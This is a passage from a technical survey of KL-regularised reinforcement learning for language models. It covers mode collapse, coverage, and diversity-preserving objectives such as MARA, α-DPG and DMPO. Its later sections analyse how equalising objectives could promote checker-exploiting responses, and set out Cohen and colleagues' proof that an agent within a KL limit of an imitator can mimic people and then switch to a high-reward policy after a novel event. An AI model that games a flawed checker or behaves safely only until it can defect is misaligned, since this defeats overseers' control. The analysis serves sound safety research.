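Cov_N is the share of the target's responses that the sampled model produces at least N times less often than the target does, so lower values are better. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio of the target's probability to the sampled model's over all responses. Chen and colleagues prove that with a perfect checker and a number of samples proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target by an amount of the same order as Cov_N.

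Developers usually judge a pre-trained model m by its log-loss, the average of −ln m(y) over text from the data distribution π. Log-loss equals the KL divergence from π to m plus a constant that does not depend on the model. This divergence is the mean of ln [π(y)/m(y)] over the same text, while the coverage profile measures the tail of that log ratio.

A model can have a lower KL than another and still have worse coverage. Suppose model A makes every response in the data e (about 2.7) times less likely than it should be and puts the remaining probability on gibberish. Its KL is 1 nat. Drawing about 2.7 times as many samples compensates for the error, and Cov_N is zero for every N from 3 upwards. Model B gives very slightly too much probability to 95% of the data's responses and makes the other 5% about 58,000 times less likely than they should be. Its KL is 0.5 nats, so it has the better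 log-loss. But if that 5% contains the solutions to hard problems, a developer who draws 1,000 responses from model B will almost never see one.

A low KL does guarantee some coverage. With t as the density ratio π(y)/m(y), the KL equals the average of t ln t − t + 1 over the model's responses. This expression is never negative, and where t is at least N it is at least t(ln N − 1). Keeping only those responses gives

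Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1)

for N above e. The guarantee improves only with the logarithm of N. With a KL of 1 nat, making sure that Cov_N is at most 0.1 takes an N of about 60,000. KL also tends to grow with the length of the response, so for long answers the bound soon becomes useless.

Actual coverage can be much better than this bound, so log-loss can also mislead by making coverage look worse than it is. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 0.001 and a model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the outcome never appears in them. If it doesn't, the model that best fits the data gives it zero probability, which makes the KL infinite even though the model misses only 0.1% of the distribution.

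When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. When the researchers lengthened the task, the final KL grew in proportion to the length, while the final coverage did not change.

Developers usually can't compute the coverage profile, because it requires the true probability of each response under the data distribution. They can when the model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are known. For other cases, Chen and colleagues designed a tournament that compares saved versions of a model with one another. In the graph-reasoning task, the tournament selected versions with better pass@N than choosing the version with the lowest KL did.

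## Why KL-regularised training can still lose diversity

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, offer a proof that it does. They train a model to write flawed reasoning steps that deceive a reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(r/β) is never zero, so every output that was possible before training stays possible. They conclude that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs.

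GX-Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. They argue in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper that, under common settings, the objective itself reduces diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. The two results are compatible because an output can keep a positive probability that is far too small for it ever to appear in practice.

### How small a positive probability can be

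If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times less likely than it was before training. For β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000. For β = 0.001 it is about 10⁴³⁴, so a response that used to appear half the time could become too rare to show up in any feasible number of samples. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimal policy concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as β approaches zero.

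Keeping such a response also barely changes the objective. A policy falls short of the best possible objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If the optimal policy gives a group of responses a total probability of q, removing the group and rescaling the rest lowers the objective by β · ln(1/(1 − q)), which is roughly β·q when q is small. With β = 0.04 and q at one in a million, the objective drops by 0.00000004 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, which is far smaller than the noise in sampled gradients.

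### What sets the ratio between two answers

GX-Chen and colleagues base their argument on the earlier formula for the ratio between two responses at the optimum:

ln [π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = ln [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on the reward gap and β. A gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001 therefore produces the factor of e¹⁰⁰ given earlier. At that β, the two probabilities stay within a factor of ten of each other only if the rewards differ by less than 2.3β, or 0.0023. A learned reward model seldom scores two good answers that closely, so nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest score, even if its lead is only noise.

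GX-Chen and colleagues checked this by training a policy over 100 possible outputs, starting from equal probabilities. At small β, the policy collapsed onto the best-scoring output. At larger β, it covered more of the good outputs but also gave more probability to poor ones.

If the two answers have equal rewards, as is usual in RLVR, the second term is zero and their ratio stays what it was under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 15% of the time and another 1% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. As the penalty weakens and β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities of the two correct answers approach 93.75% and 6.25%, which is still a ratio of 15 to 1.

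Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues want all high-reward answers to have a high probability, which this optimum does not achieve. But the rarer answer is six times as common as before, and the correct answers are as varied as under the reference policy. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" in the paper's title therefore fits unequal rewards under a weak penalty better than equal rewards, where the optimum only preserves an existing imbalance.

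When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the more common answer wins at large β and the better one at small β. The preference flips at

β = [r(b) − r(a)] / ln [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)]

In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy. The rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The flip is at 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and trained policies did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula also shows how quickly the balance tips:

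| β | More likely answer at the optimum | By what factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Common, reward 0.75 | 4.1 |
| 0.15 | Common, reward 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | Rare, reward 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | Rare, reward 1 | 10 billion |

One value of β can make two answers equally likely, but it will rarely do so for three, because r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) would have to be the same for all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards instead of β.

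### A forward KL penalty changes the optimum

Some researchers have switched to a forward KL penalty in the hope of covering more answers. Adding a little probability to response y then raises the average reward by r(y) and lowers the penalty by β·π_ref(y)/π(y), per unit of probability. At the optimum, the sum of the two must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability between responses would improve the objective. If we call that common value Λ and solve for π(y), we get

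π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is above the highest reward and takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference proportions at every β.

When two answers have unequal rewards, the worse one loses much less probability under forward KL than under reverse KL. Suppose the two answers start with equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001. The forward KL optimum still gives the worse answer once in 200 responses, while the reverse KL optimum gives it a probability below 10⁻⁴³. However, forward KL protects much less against rare exploits. If a one-in-a-million response scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a forward KL penalty with β = 0.1 gives that response a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.022 under reverse KL.

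Reverse KL is commonly described as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", which led to the hope that forward KL would preserve diversity. These terms apply to fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to approximate a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the gap between them. When GX-Chen and colleagues instead used a distribution that could set each outcome's probability separately, minimising either form of KL reproduced both peaks.

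In reward training, the direction of the KL penalty also changes the target. Training with a reverse KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to π\*, but GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. With either penalty, the optimal policy can be spread out or concentrated, depending on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

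### Collapse on the way to a spread-out optimum

Training can also lose diversity when the optimal policy spreads probability over several answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number if the format was right. They used an ordinary KL penalty and tried several values of β and random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers.

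Most of these runs ended on 1, which the base model also favoured. Any run that ended on 2 did not reach the optimum, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the base model's preference for 1. Unless the base model hardly ever produced 2, the runs that ended on 1 also missed the optimum, by putting too much probability on 1. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a fault in the training process than in the objective.

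Ordinary gradient updates can produce this result. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient of the average reward raises each correct answer's raw score at a rate equal to its current probability times the total probability of wrong answers, so common correct answers gain faster than rare ones. If training follows this gradient exactly with no penalty, and all wrong answers are treated as one outcome, the ratio between the two correct answers that start at 15% and 1% grows from 15 to about 320 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. The rarer answer falls to 0.3%, whereas the KL-penalised optimum with the same accuracy would give it 6.2%.

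*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective. It describes KL regularisation as only opposing that pressure, and as needing careful tuning to do so. A weak penalty corrects the imbalance slowly, so training may end before the correction is complete.

Random sampling during training can reduce a policy's diversity even after the policy stops making mistakes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, study a task where the model must find a path between two nodes of a graph and every valid path earns the same reward. They prove that if a policy no longer takes wrong steps and trains without a KL penalty, its expected divergence from the uniform distribution over correct steps never decreases from one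 update to the next.

Training can lose diversity because each update raises the score of the step the policy happened to sample and lowers the others. These changes average to zero, but nothing reverses a random shift, and the policy seldom samples a step that has become rare. GRPO avoids this particular drift when every response in a group is correct, because it subtracts the group's average reward and so makes no update.

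Wang and colleagues then tested the KL penalty on a one-layer transformer trained to find paths in a random graph of 100 nodes. They first used supervised training on ten random paths for each training pair of nodes. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, accuracy on the training pairs rose to 100%, while the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples fell until the model gave only one path per pair. As this diversity disappeared, further training lowered accuracy on new pairs. With a KL penalty, the model kept many paths but did not reach the same training accuracy. A stronger penalty increased diversity and lowered accuracy.

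Wang and colleagues' formula for the points where training can settle explains the trade-off. Each step has either zero probability or its base probability times exp(v/β), rescaled, where v is the chance that the step leads to a valid path and β is the penalty weight. A useful step that the base model rarely took therefore cannot become very common under a strong penalty. The formula allows zero because a step that the policy never samples produces no update, so the penalty has to act before the step disappears. The model is tiny, but because they varied the penalty weight directly, this is good evidence that the penalty itself preserves diversity and that this has a drawback.

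### When the model cannot represent the optimum

As β falls, the optimum for a checker that returns 1 or 0 approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. Dymetman argues that a language model may be unable to represent this filtered model, and cites proofs that for some simple checkers no standard language model can match it exactly. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, since the model only has to give a high probability to one token at each position. Matching the filtered model requires it to coordinate its probabilities at every point where correct answers diverge.

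When β is small, a slight advantage in accuracy can outweigh a large loss of variety. In one of Dymetman's examples, there are three correct answers and the reference policy is right half the time. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their reference proportions, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.44 nats. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its responses, with a divergence of 1.22 nats. The second policy scores higher on the regularised objective when β is below about 0.064, which is the 0.05 gain in accuracy divided by the 0.78 nats of extra divergence.

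GX-Chen and colleagues treat large language models as flexible enough to match the optimal distribution, while Dymetman regards a mismatch as the normal case. If the network cannot match the optimal distribution, minimising reverse KL to it can favour a policy that covers only part of it, which is the mode-seeking behaviour that GX-Chen and colleagues set aside.

Dymetman tested the argument on an artificial language of three tokens and 27 sequences, each three tokens long. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The trained model predicted the last token from the middle one alone, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to one of them. The results were similar for other random base models.

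The last stage of this collapse must come from the optimiser stopping short of the best policy, rather than from the model's limitation. Even the restricted model can produce all three repeated-token sequences, in any proportions, without ever being wrong. Keeping them in their reference proportions gives a lower KL divergence than producing only one, so producing only one is never optimal. Dymetman observed the same fault in an unrestricted model, where the strong early push towards correctness led to a nearly fixed answer. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

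However, the limitation forces a choice between variety and accuracy. The restricted policy closest to the filtered model by forward KL was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. He tests this link only on this toy language, so its importance for real language models is unknown.

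### What measurements before and after training show

Whether a model has lost diversity can depend on how diversity is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests with a learned reward model. Ordinary GRPO lowered a score for diversity of meaning from 0.220 to 0.193 but raised a score for diversity of wording from 0.413 to 0.497. The average number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96 with a standard error of about 0.25.

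In RLVR, the debate centres on pass@k. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) traces it to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, in which trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover for Qwen3-14B. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem, from 20 solved to 19.

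On the training problems, the exact optimum for each prompt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which raises pass@k for every k. The base model can have a higher pass@k than the trained one only if training has lowered the success rate on some problems.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers one explanation, in which the policy chooses among solution strategies shared across prompts. Suppose one strategy solves 80% of problems, a second solves the other 20%, and the base model uses each half the time on every problem. Optimising over strategies with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 makes the first about 400 times as likely as the second. Pass@1 rises from 50% to 80%, but pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 83%. In such a model, pass@k would instead rise for every k if the favoured strategy were at least as good as the other on every problem.

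Another explanation is that training rarely samples the correct answers to hard problems. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model solves only occasionally. If the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a group of eight responses has a 92% chance of containing no correct answer. That problem then gives GRPO no learning signal, while updates from other problems can still make the rare solution less likely. Zhou tested a method that holds the model close to the base on such problems and trains normally on the rest. It beat ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics across three seeds, with single attempts and with large numbers of attempts. This supports the explanation and suggests that where a KL limit applies can matter as much as its overall strength.

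Other results suggest that the loss may be less general. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* argues that researchers should compare the base and trained models problem by problem, and shows that limits on response length can create or hide a crossover. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so a tight limit cuts off more of their responses. In a comparison of the 1.5-billion-parameter model DeepScaleR with its base on 1,000 prompts, the tightest limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses.

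The quality of the reward also matters. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained on correct labels beat its base model at every number of attempts (k). On an easier mathematics test, a model trained entirely on wrong labels matched the base model at one attempt but fell behind as k grew. On harder tests, it was worse than the base model at almost every k.

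*AuXSpec* (2026) reports the clearest gain, with a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the supervised model it started from. It solved more problems in eight attempts than the supervised model did in 256. Within 256 attempts, it solved 33 problems that the supervised model did not, and missed one that the supervised model solved. The comparison leaves out any diversity already lost during supervised fine-tuning, which caused most of the diversity loss in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

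The 33 problems also do not prove that reinforcement learning created solutions the starting model could never produce. If that model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

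## Objectives that spread probability over more good answers

A developer who wants varied answers can first choose how the trained policy should spread its probability, then train it towards that distribution. Under the usual objective, the spread depends on the rewards, the reference policy and β together, so the developer controls it only indirectly.

### Choosing the target before the divergence

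Replacing a reverse KL penalty with a forward KL or χ² penalty changes the optimal policy. If training instead fits the policy to a target distribution, the divergence measures the policy's distance from that target and is zero when the two match. All such divergences therefore have the same optimum if the policy can match the target exactly.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, separated these two choices in a method called f-DPG. The method has to calculate the target's probability for a given response, but it never has to sample from the target. Each step samples a response y from the current policy π and gives it the score

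−f′(π(y)/p(y))

where p is the target and f′ is the slope of the function f that defines the divergence. An ordinary policy update then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Apart from constants, the score is ln(p/π) for reverse KL and p/π for forward KL. Both are high for a response that the policy gives less often than the target does, but the forward KL score grows much faster as the response becomes rarer.

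A target can also express goals that no fixed score for single responses captures, such as an even balance of men and women across all the texts a model writes.

Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks and found that none was best overall. Training with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, often brought the policy closer to the target than training with forward KL, even as measured by forward KL. Jensen–Shannon must have been easier to optimise, because no policy has a lower forward KL than the one that minimises it.

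### Giving every good answer the same probability

GX-Chen and colleagues choose a target in which all high-reward answers are equally likely, and they reach it by editing the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. Set a threshold for a good answer. If the reward has no natural scale, an upper percentile of the sampled rewards will do.
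2. Among the sampled responses that reach the threshold, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every response y that reaches the threshold with r(z) + β ln [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. Other responses keep their rewards.

The KL-penalised optimum gives each response y a weight of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With the new reward, every good answer has the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β), because the differences in reference probability cancel.

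Suppose β is 0.1 and the two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.01. The common answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the rarer one's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 15, or about 1.27. Each answer then has a probability of 0.4999 at MARA's optimum, compared with 0.937 and 0.062 at the ordinary optimum. A user who asks eight times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing the rarer answer under the ordinary optimum, and less than 1% under MARA.

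The correction also removes differences in reward above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, an answer that scores 0.75 becomes as likely as one that scores 1. Lowering the threshold therefore equalises more answers but reduces their average quality.

When the task was to pick 1 or 2 at random, nearly every ordinary run settled on one number, but many MARA runs produced both about equally often and still used the right format. MARA worked with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty.

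The results on open-ended chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group, and trained Qwen3-1.7B. On a reward model not used in training, responses scored 1.28 with plain RLOO, 1.45 with MARA and reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA and forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.88, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25. The gain in distinct answers with reverse KL is small enough to be noise, and neither version of MARA improved the score for diversity of meaning.

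The chemistry experiments used a language model that writes molecules as text. The reward combined a molecule's predicted binding strength to its target with how easy it is to make. Adding MARA to the REINVENT algorithm produced 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average within a fixed number of reward evaluations, across two tasks and two quality thresholds. With five seeds per setting, several of these gains are smaller than the variation between seeds. The number of structurally dissimilar groups of molecules did not rise consistently, and in one setting it fell from 67 to 59. MARA spreads probability more evenly over sampled answers but does not measure how different those answers are.

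### Keeping the correct answers in proportion

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, take the reference policy restricted to correct answers as their target. If s is the share of reference responses that are correct, the target is

p(y) = π_ref(y)/s for a correct response, and 0 for a wrong one

The KL-penalised optimum approaches this distribution as β falls to zero, so the target keeps the 15 to 1 imbalance between the two correct answers. The way training approaches that target is new.

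Their method, α-DPG, applies f-DPG with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. A sampled response gets the score

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. Suppose that training has pushed the common answer to 98.7% and the rarer one down to 0.3%, as unpenalised updates do in the example from the previous section. Wrong answers score −1 at every α, and the common answer scores close to 0. The rarer answer scores 10 at α = 0, about 3.5 at α = 0.5 and only 0.003 at α = 0.999. A low α thus rewards the policy strongly for recovering a neglected answer, while an α near 1 is almost the same as a plain reward for correctness. In either case, the policy must still sample the answer before it can learn from it. With four samples per problem, it would draw an answer with a probability of 0.3% about once in 80 attempts at the problem.

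Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the same paper, prove a formula that explains the trade-off. If c is the policy's chance of being correct, the divergence is

(1 − c^α)/(α(1 − α)) + c^α × D

where D is the divergence between the policy's mix of correct answers and the target's mix. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, and accuracy matters far more than the mix. In their example, there are three possible answers, the middle one is wrong, and the target gives the other two 0.5 each:

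| Policy | Divergence at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 34.1 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.05 | 10.6 |

The balanced policy scores best under forward KL (α = 0), even though it is wrong a third of the time. At α = 0.99, the two policies that are right 90% of the time score almost the same, although one of them gives one correct answer almost no probability.

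### Precision and coverage in theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They started from a 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek, trained it on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. The main baseline was GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
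|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Given 256 attempts per problem, the model trained with α = 0.25 solved seven problems that the reference policy had failed, and failed three that the reference policy had solved. With α = 0.999, it gained six problems and lost sixteen. Training with α = 0.25 also narrowed the range of lemmas used in proofs much less than GRPO without a penalty did. On one test problem, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof sixteen times.

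The advantage over simpler methods is small. With α = 0.25, the model solved only three more problems (1.5 percentage points) than with GRPO and an ordinary KL penalty, and only one strong penalty was tested. Small changes in α also moved the results by several problems, with pass@256 at 84.5%, 86.0% and 81.5% for α = 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. The broad trade-off is clear, but the best α can't be identified from these data.

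In ordinary mathematics, gaining coverage meant a larger loss of single-attempt accuracy. Kruszewski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and tested it on another set, Minerva. GRPO scored 30.9% on pass@1 and 61.0% on pass@256. α-DPG with α = 0.9 scored 3.7 points higher on pass@256, at 64.7%, but 9.4 points lower on pass@1, at 21.5%. RLOO lost far less accuracy, scoring 30.4% on pass@1 and 63.3% on pass@256. Trading pass@1 for pass@256 therefore makes sense when a checker can pick out the successes from many attempts, as in theorem proving, but rarely when a user reads a single answer.

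It makes even less sense when the checker tests whether a response obeys a safety rule, because every failure matters. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their method follows the checker less strictly and that this could be more concerning outside mathematics.

The paper attributes GRPO's loss of diversity to reverse KL, but its experiments do not establish whether the cause is the path of training or the network's inability to represent the target. It proposes raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high α throughout, the path of training would be part of the cause.

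### Matching probabilities within a group

Minimising forward KL to a target distribution normally requires samples from the target, which nobody can draw directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, avoid this problem by comparing probabilities only within each group of responses that GRPO has already sampled. Their method, distribution-matching policy optimisation (DMPO), gives each response a target share proportional to exp(r/T), where r is its reward and T is a temperature. If four responses score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 and T is 1, their target shares are 0.34, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.12.

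DMPO computes the policy's own shares from each response's average log-probability per token, so that long responses are not at a disadvantage. It then adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. Li and colleagues use squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become arbitrarily large when the policy gives a response a very small share.

This approximation to forward KL is loose. Squared error is symmetric, so it has no forward or reverse direction. The sampled group also leaves out any good answer the policy has stopped producing, which is where forward KL to the full target would give the largest penalty.

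Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also changes the target. For two 400-token responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the target shares at T = 1 differ by a factor of only 1.1. Matching that factor requires a difference of 0.1 in average log-probability per token, which makes the higher-reward response e⁴⁰ times more likely as a whole. A perfect match therefore does not imply that the policy samples responses in proportion to exp(r/T), contrary to the paper's conclusion. The added term does encourage similar probabilities for sampled responses with equal rewards and lengths.

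Li and colleagues tested DMPO on problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where valid solutions are plentiful and good ones are rare. The quality ratio compares each solution with the one a conventional solver finds, and an invalid solution scores zero:

| Test | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation problems in text, quality ratio | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Optimisation problems in images, quality ratio | 38.4% | 43.1% |
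| Six mathematics tests, average accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Seven visual reasoning tests, average accuracy | 36.8% | 37.1% |

The models had about 7 billion parameters, and those in the last row were trained only on the image problems. DMPO found better solutions, but these scores do not measure how many different solutions it found. The policy's entropy was lower under DMPO than under GRPO, which the paper describes as "structured diversity". Better exploration early in training could explain both results, since a policy can search widely and then settle on a good strategy. That would be useful, but users would not necessarily see more varied answers.

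The added term was not enough by itself. On the image problems, training on it without the GRPO loss gave a quality ratio of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO alone.

### What the methods cost

All three methods fit into existing training code. MARA uses the reference policy's probability for each sampled response, which code with a KL penalty already computes. α-DPG also uses this probability, so it requires more computing resources than GRPO without a KL penalty, which can run without the reference model. DMPO's added term uses only the trained policy's probabilities and the rewards.

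α-DPG also has to estimate s, the share of reference responses that are correct. Kruszewski and colleagues first did this by drawing 128 reference responses for each Lean problem. That is about 1.25 million responses, twelve times as many as the training run itself used. The published version estimates s from the four responses that training samples anyway, and a comparison found no clear advantage for the expensive estimate.

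None of the three papers compares its method with either of the others. All three use GRPO as a baseline, but on different tasks and with different models, so their gains over it can't be ranked. The methods also differ in purpose, as MARA aims to make good answers equally likely, α-DPG aims to keep them in their reference proportions, and DMPO mainly aims to find better solutions.

### When the checker accepts a bad answer

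Equalising answers may also promote exploits. This is an inference from the formulas, since none of these papers trains with a checker that it knows to be flawed. For a response above MARA's threshold, the new reward minus the KL penalty is

r(z) + β ln [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] − β ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(z) + β ln π_ref(z) − β ln π(y)

The objective no longer contains the reference probability of y, so it no longer penalizes a response for being rare under the reference policy.

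Suppose the checker accepts the two correct answers and also a one-in-a-million response that exploits a bug. The target that keeps reference proportions gives the exploit a probability of 0.000006, while MARA's target gives it a third. By the event bounds, any policy that gives the exploit a third of its probability must have a KL divergence of at least 4.0 nats and a χ² of at least 111,000. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow MARA's target, but a χ² limit of 100 would not.

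With real text the effect could be larger, because MARA equalises probability across individual strings, not across kinds of answer. If the checker accepts ten ways of writing a correct solution and a thousand ways of writing an exploit, the exploits get 99% of the target probability. In practice, training must sample an exploit before it can promote it. Even then, at a β of 0.001, the correction for a one-in-a-million response adds only about 0.012 to its reward. The chat experiment is also somewhat reassuring because a second reward model preferred the MARA responses on average, though that average could hide an exploit that is still rare.

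Keeping the reference proportions is safer only where the reference policy often succeeds. The target multiplies the probability of every accepted response by 1/s, which is 6.25 in this example. If the reference policy solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the same exploit gets about 1% of the target's probability, and if nothing else passes the checker, it gets all of it. A low α also favors accepted responses more strongly on problems the reference policy rarely solves. At the start of training with α = 0, an accepted response scores 1/s higher than a rejected one, up to a maximum of 11, while at α = 0.999 the difference is close to 1 on every problem.

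A developer could combine a target with a separate limit on divergence from the reference policy. The table shows the limits that are just loose enough for each target when the checker accepts only the two correct answers. It also gives the highest probability that each limit would then allow a one-in-a-million exploit:

| Limit | Needed to keep proportions | Highest exploit probability | Needed to equalise | Highest exploit probability |
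|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.83 nats | 0.17 | 2.56 nats | 0.22 |
| χ² | 5.25 | 0.002 | 25.7 | 0.005 |
| Ratio cap | 6.25 | 0.000006 | 50 | 0.00005 |

With either target, a KL limit gives little protection against the exploit. A ratio cap of 50 lets the rarer correct answer rise from 1% to 50% while holding the exploit, which starts at one in a million, to one in 20,000. If the rarer correct answer also started at one in a million, the cap would hold it to one in 20,000.

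## When the reference model is itself wrong or unsafe

A divergence limit keeps the trained policy near its reference, even if the reference behaves badly. The reference may imitate trusted people but give some probability to things they would never do, and reward training can increase that probability. Or the reference may already produce outputs that nobody wants, which the limit may preserve.

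### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Developers train a language model to imitate people by minimising its log-loss on human text, which also minimises the KL divergence from the people to the model. This penalises the model heavily for missing things people do, but hardly at all for adding things people never do.

Cohen and colleagues show the consequence with a two-outcome example. Suppose that a trusted person never takes a certain action and that the imitator takes it with probability 0.005. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never takes.

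Reward training can also make the action more common. If the action earns a high reward, a KL divergence limit of 1 nat from the imitator allows the action's probability to rise from 0.005 to 0.30.

More data reduces the imitator's error, but far too slowly to make a KL limit safe. If the imitator follows Laplace's rule of succession, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an action that never occurred in n trials. The earlier bounds imply that, even if the action never occurred in a million trials, training under a limit of 1 nat could still raise its probability to 9.5%. Keeping it below 1% would take about 10⁴⁶ trials.

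### Why a new event weakens the limit

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper concerns a much better imitator, which gives a starting weight to every computer program that might be generating the trusted people's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more. As the imitator observes people, it shifts weight towards the programs that predict them well, and its own prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal model of ideal prediction that no real computer can run exactly.

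Suppose that an agent must stay within some KL divergence of this imitator, and that something happens which has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy then exists with nearly the highest possible expected reward and a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people behaved. The proof has four steps:

1. Every program that the imitator considers has a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and from then on it follows a high-reward policy that it finds by search.
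2. The twin is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is what it takes to describe the event, the reward, the target level of reward and the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until the event occurs, the twin and the original predict exactly the same things, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event occurs, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of all the weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it.

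The density ratio of the high-reward policy is therefore at most 2^Δ, and its KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2 nats. (With natural logarithms, the bound stated in the paper is about twice as loose.) If Δ is 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats. This total does not grow with time, because each action the policy takes shifts the imitator's weight towards the twins, which predicted it. The agent can also imitate people until the event occurs and save nearly all of its budget for the switch.

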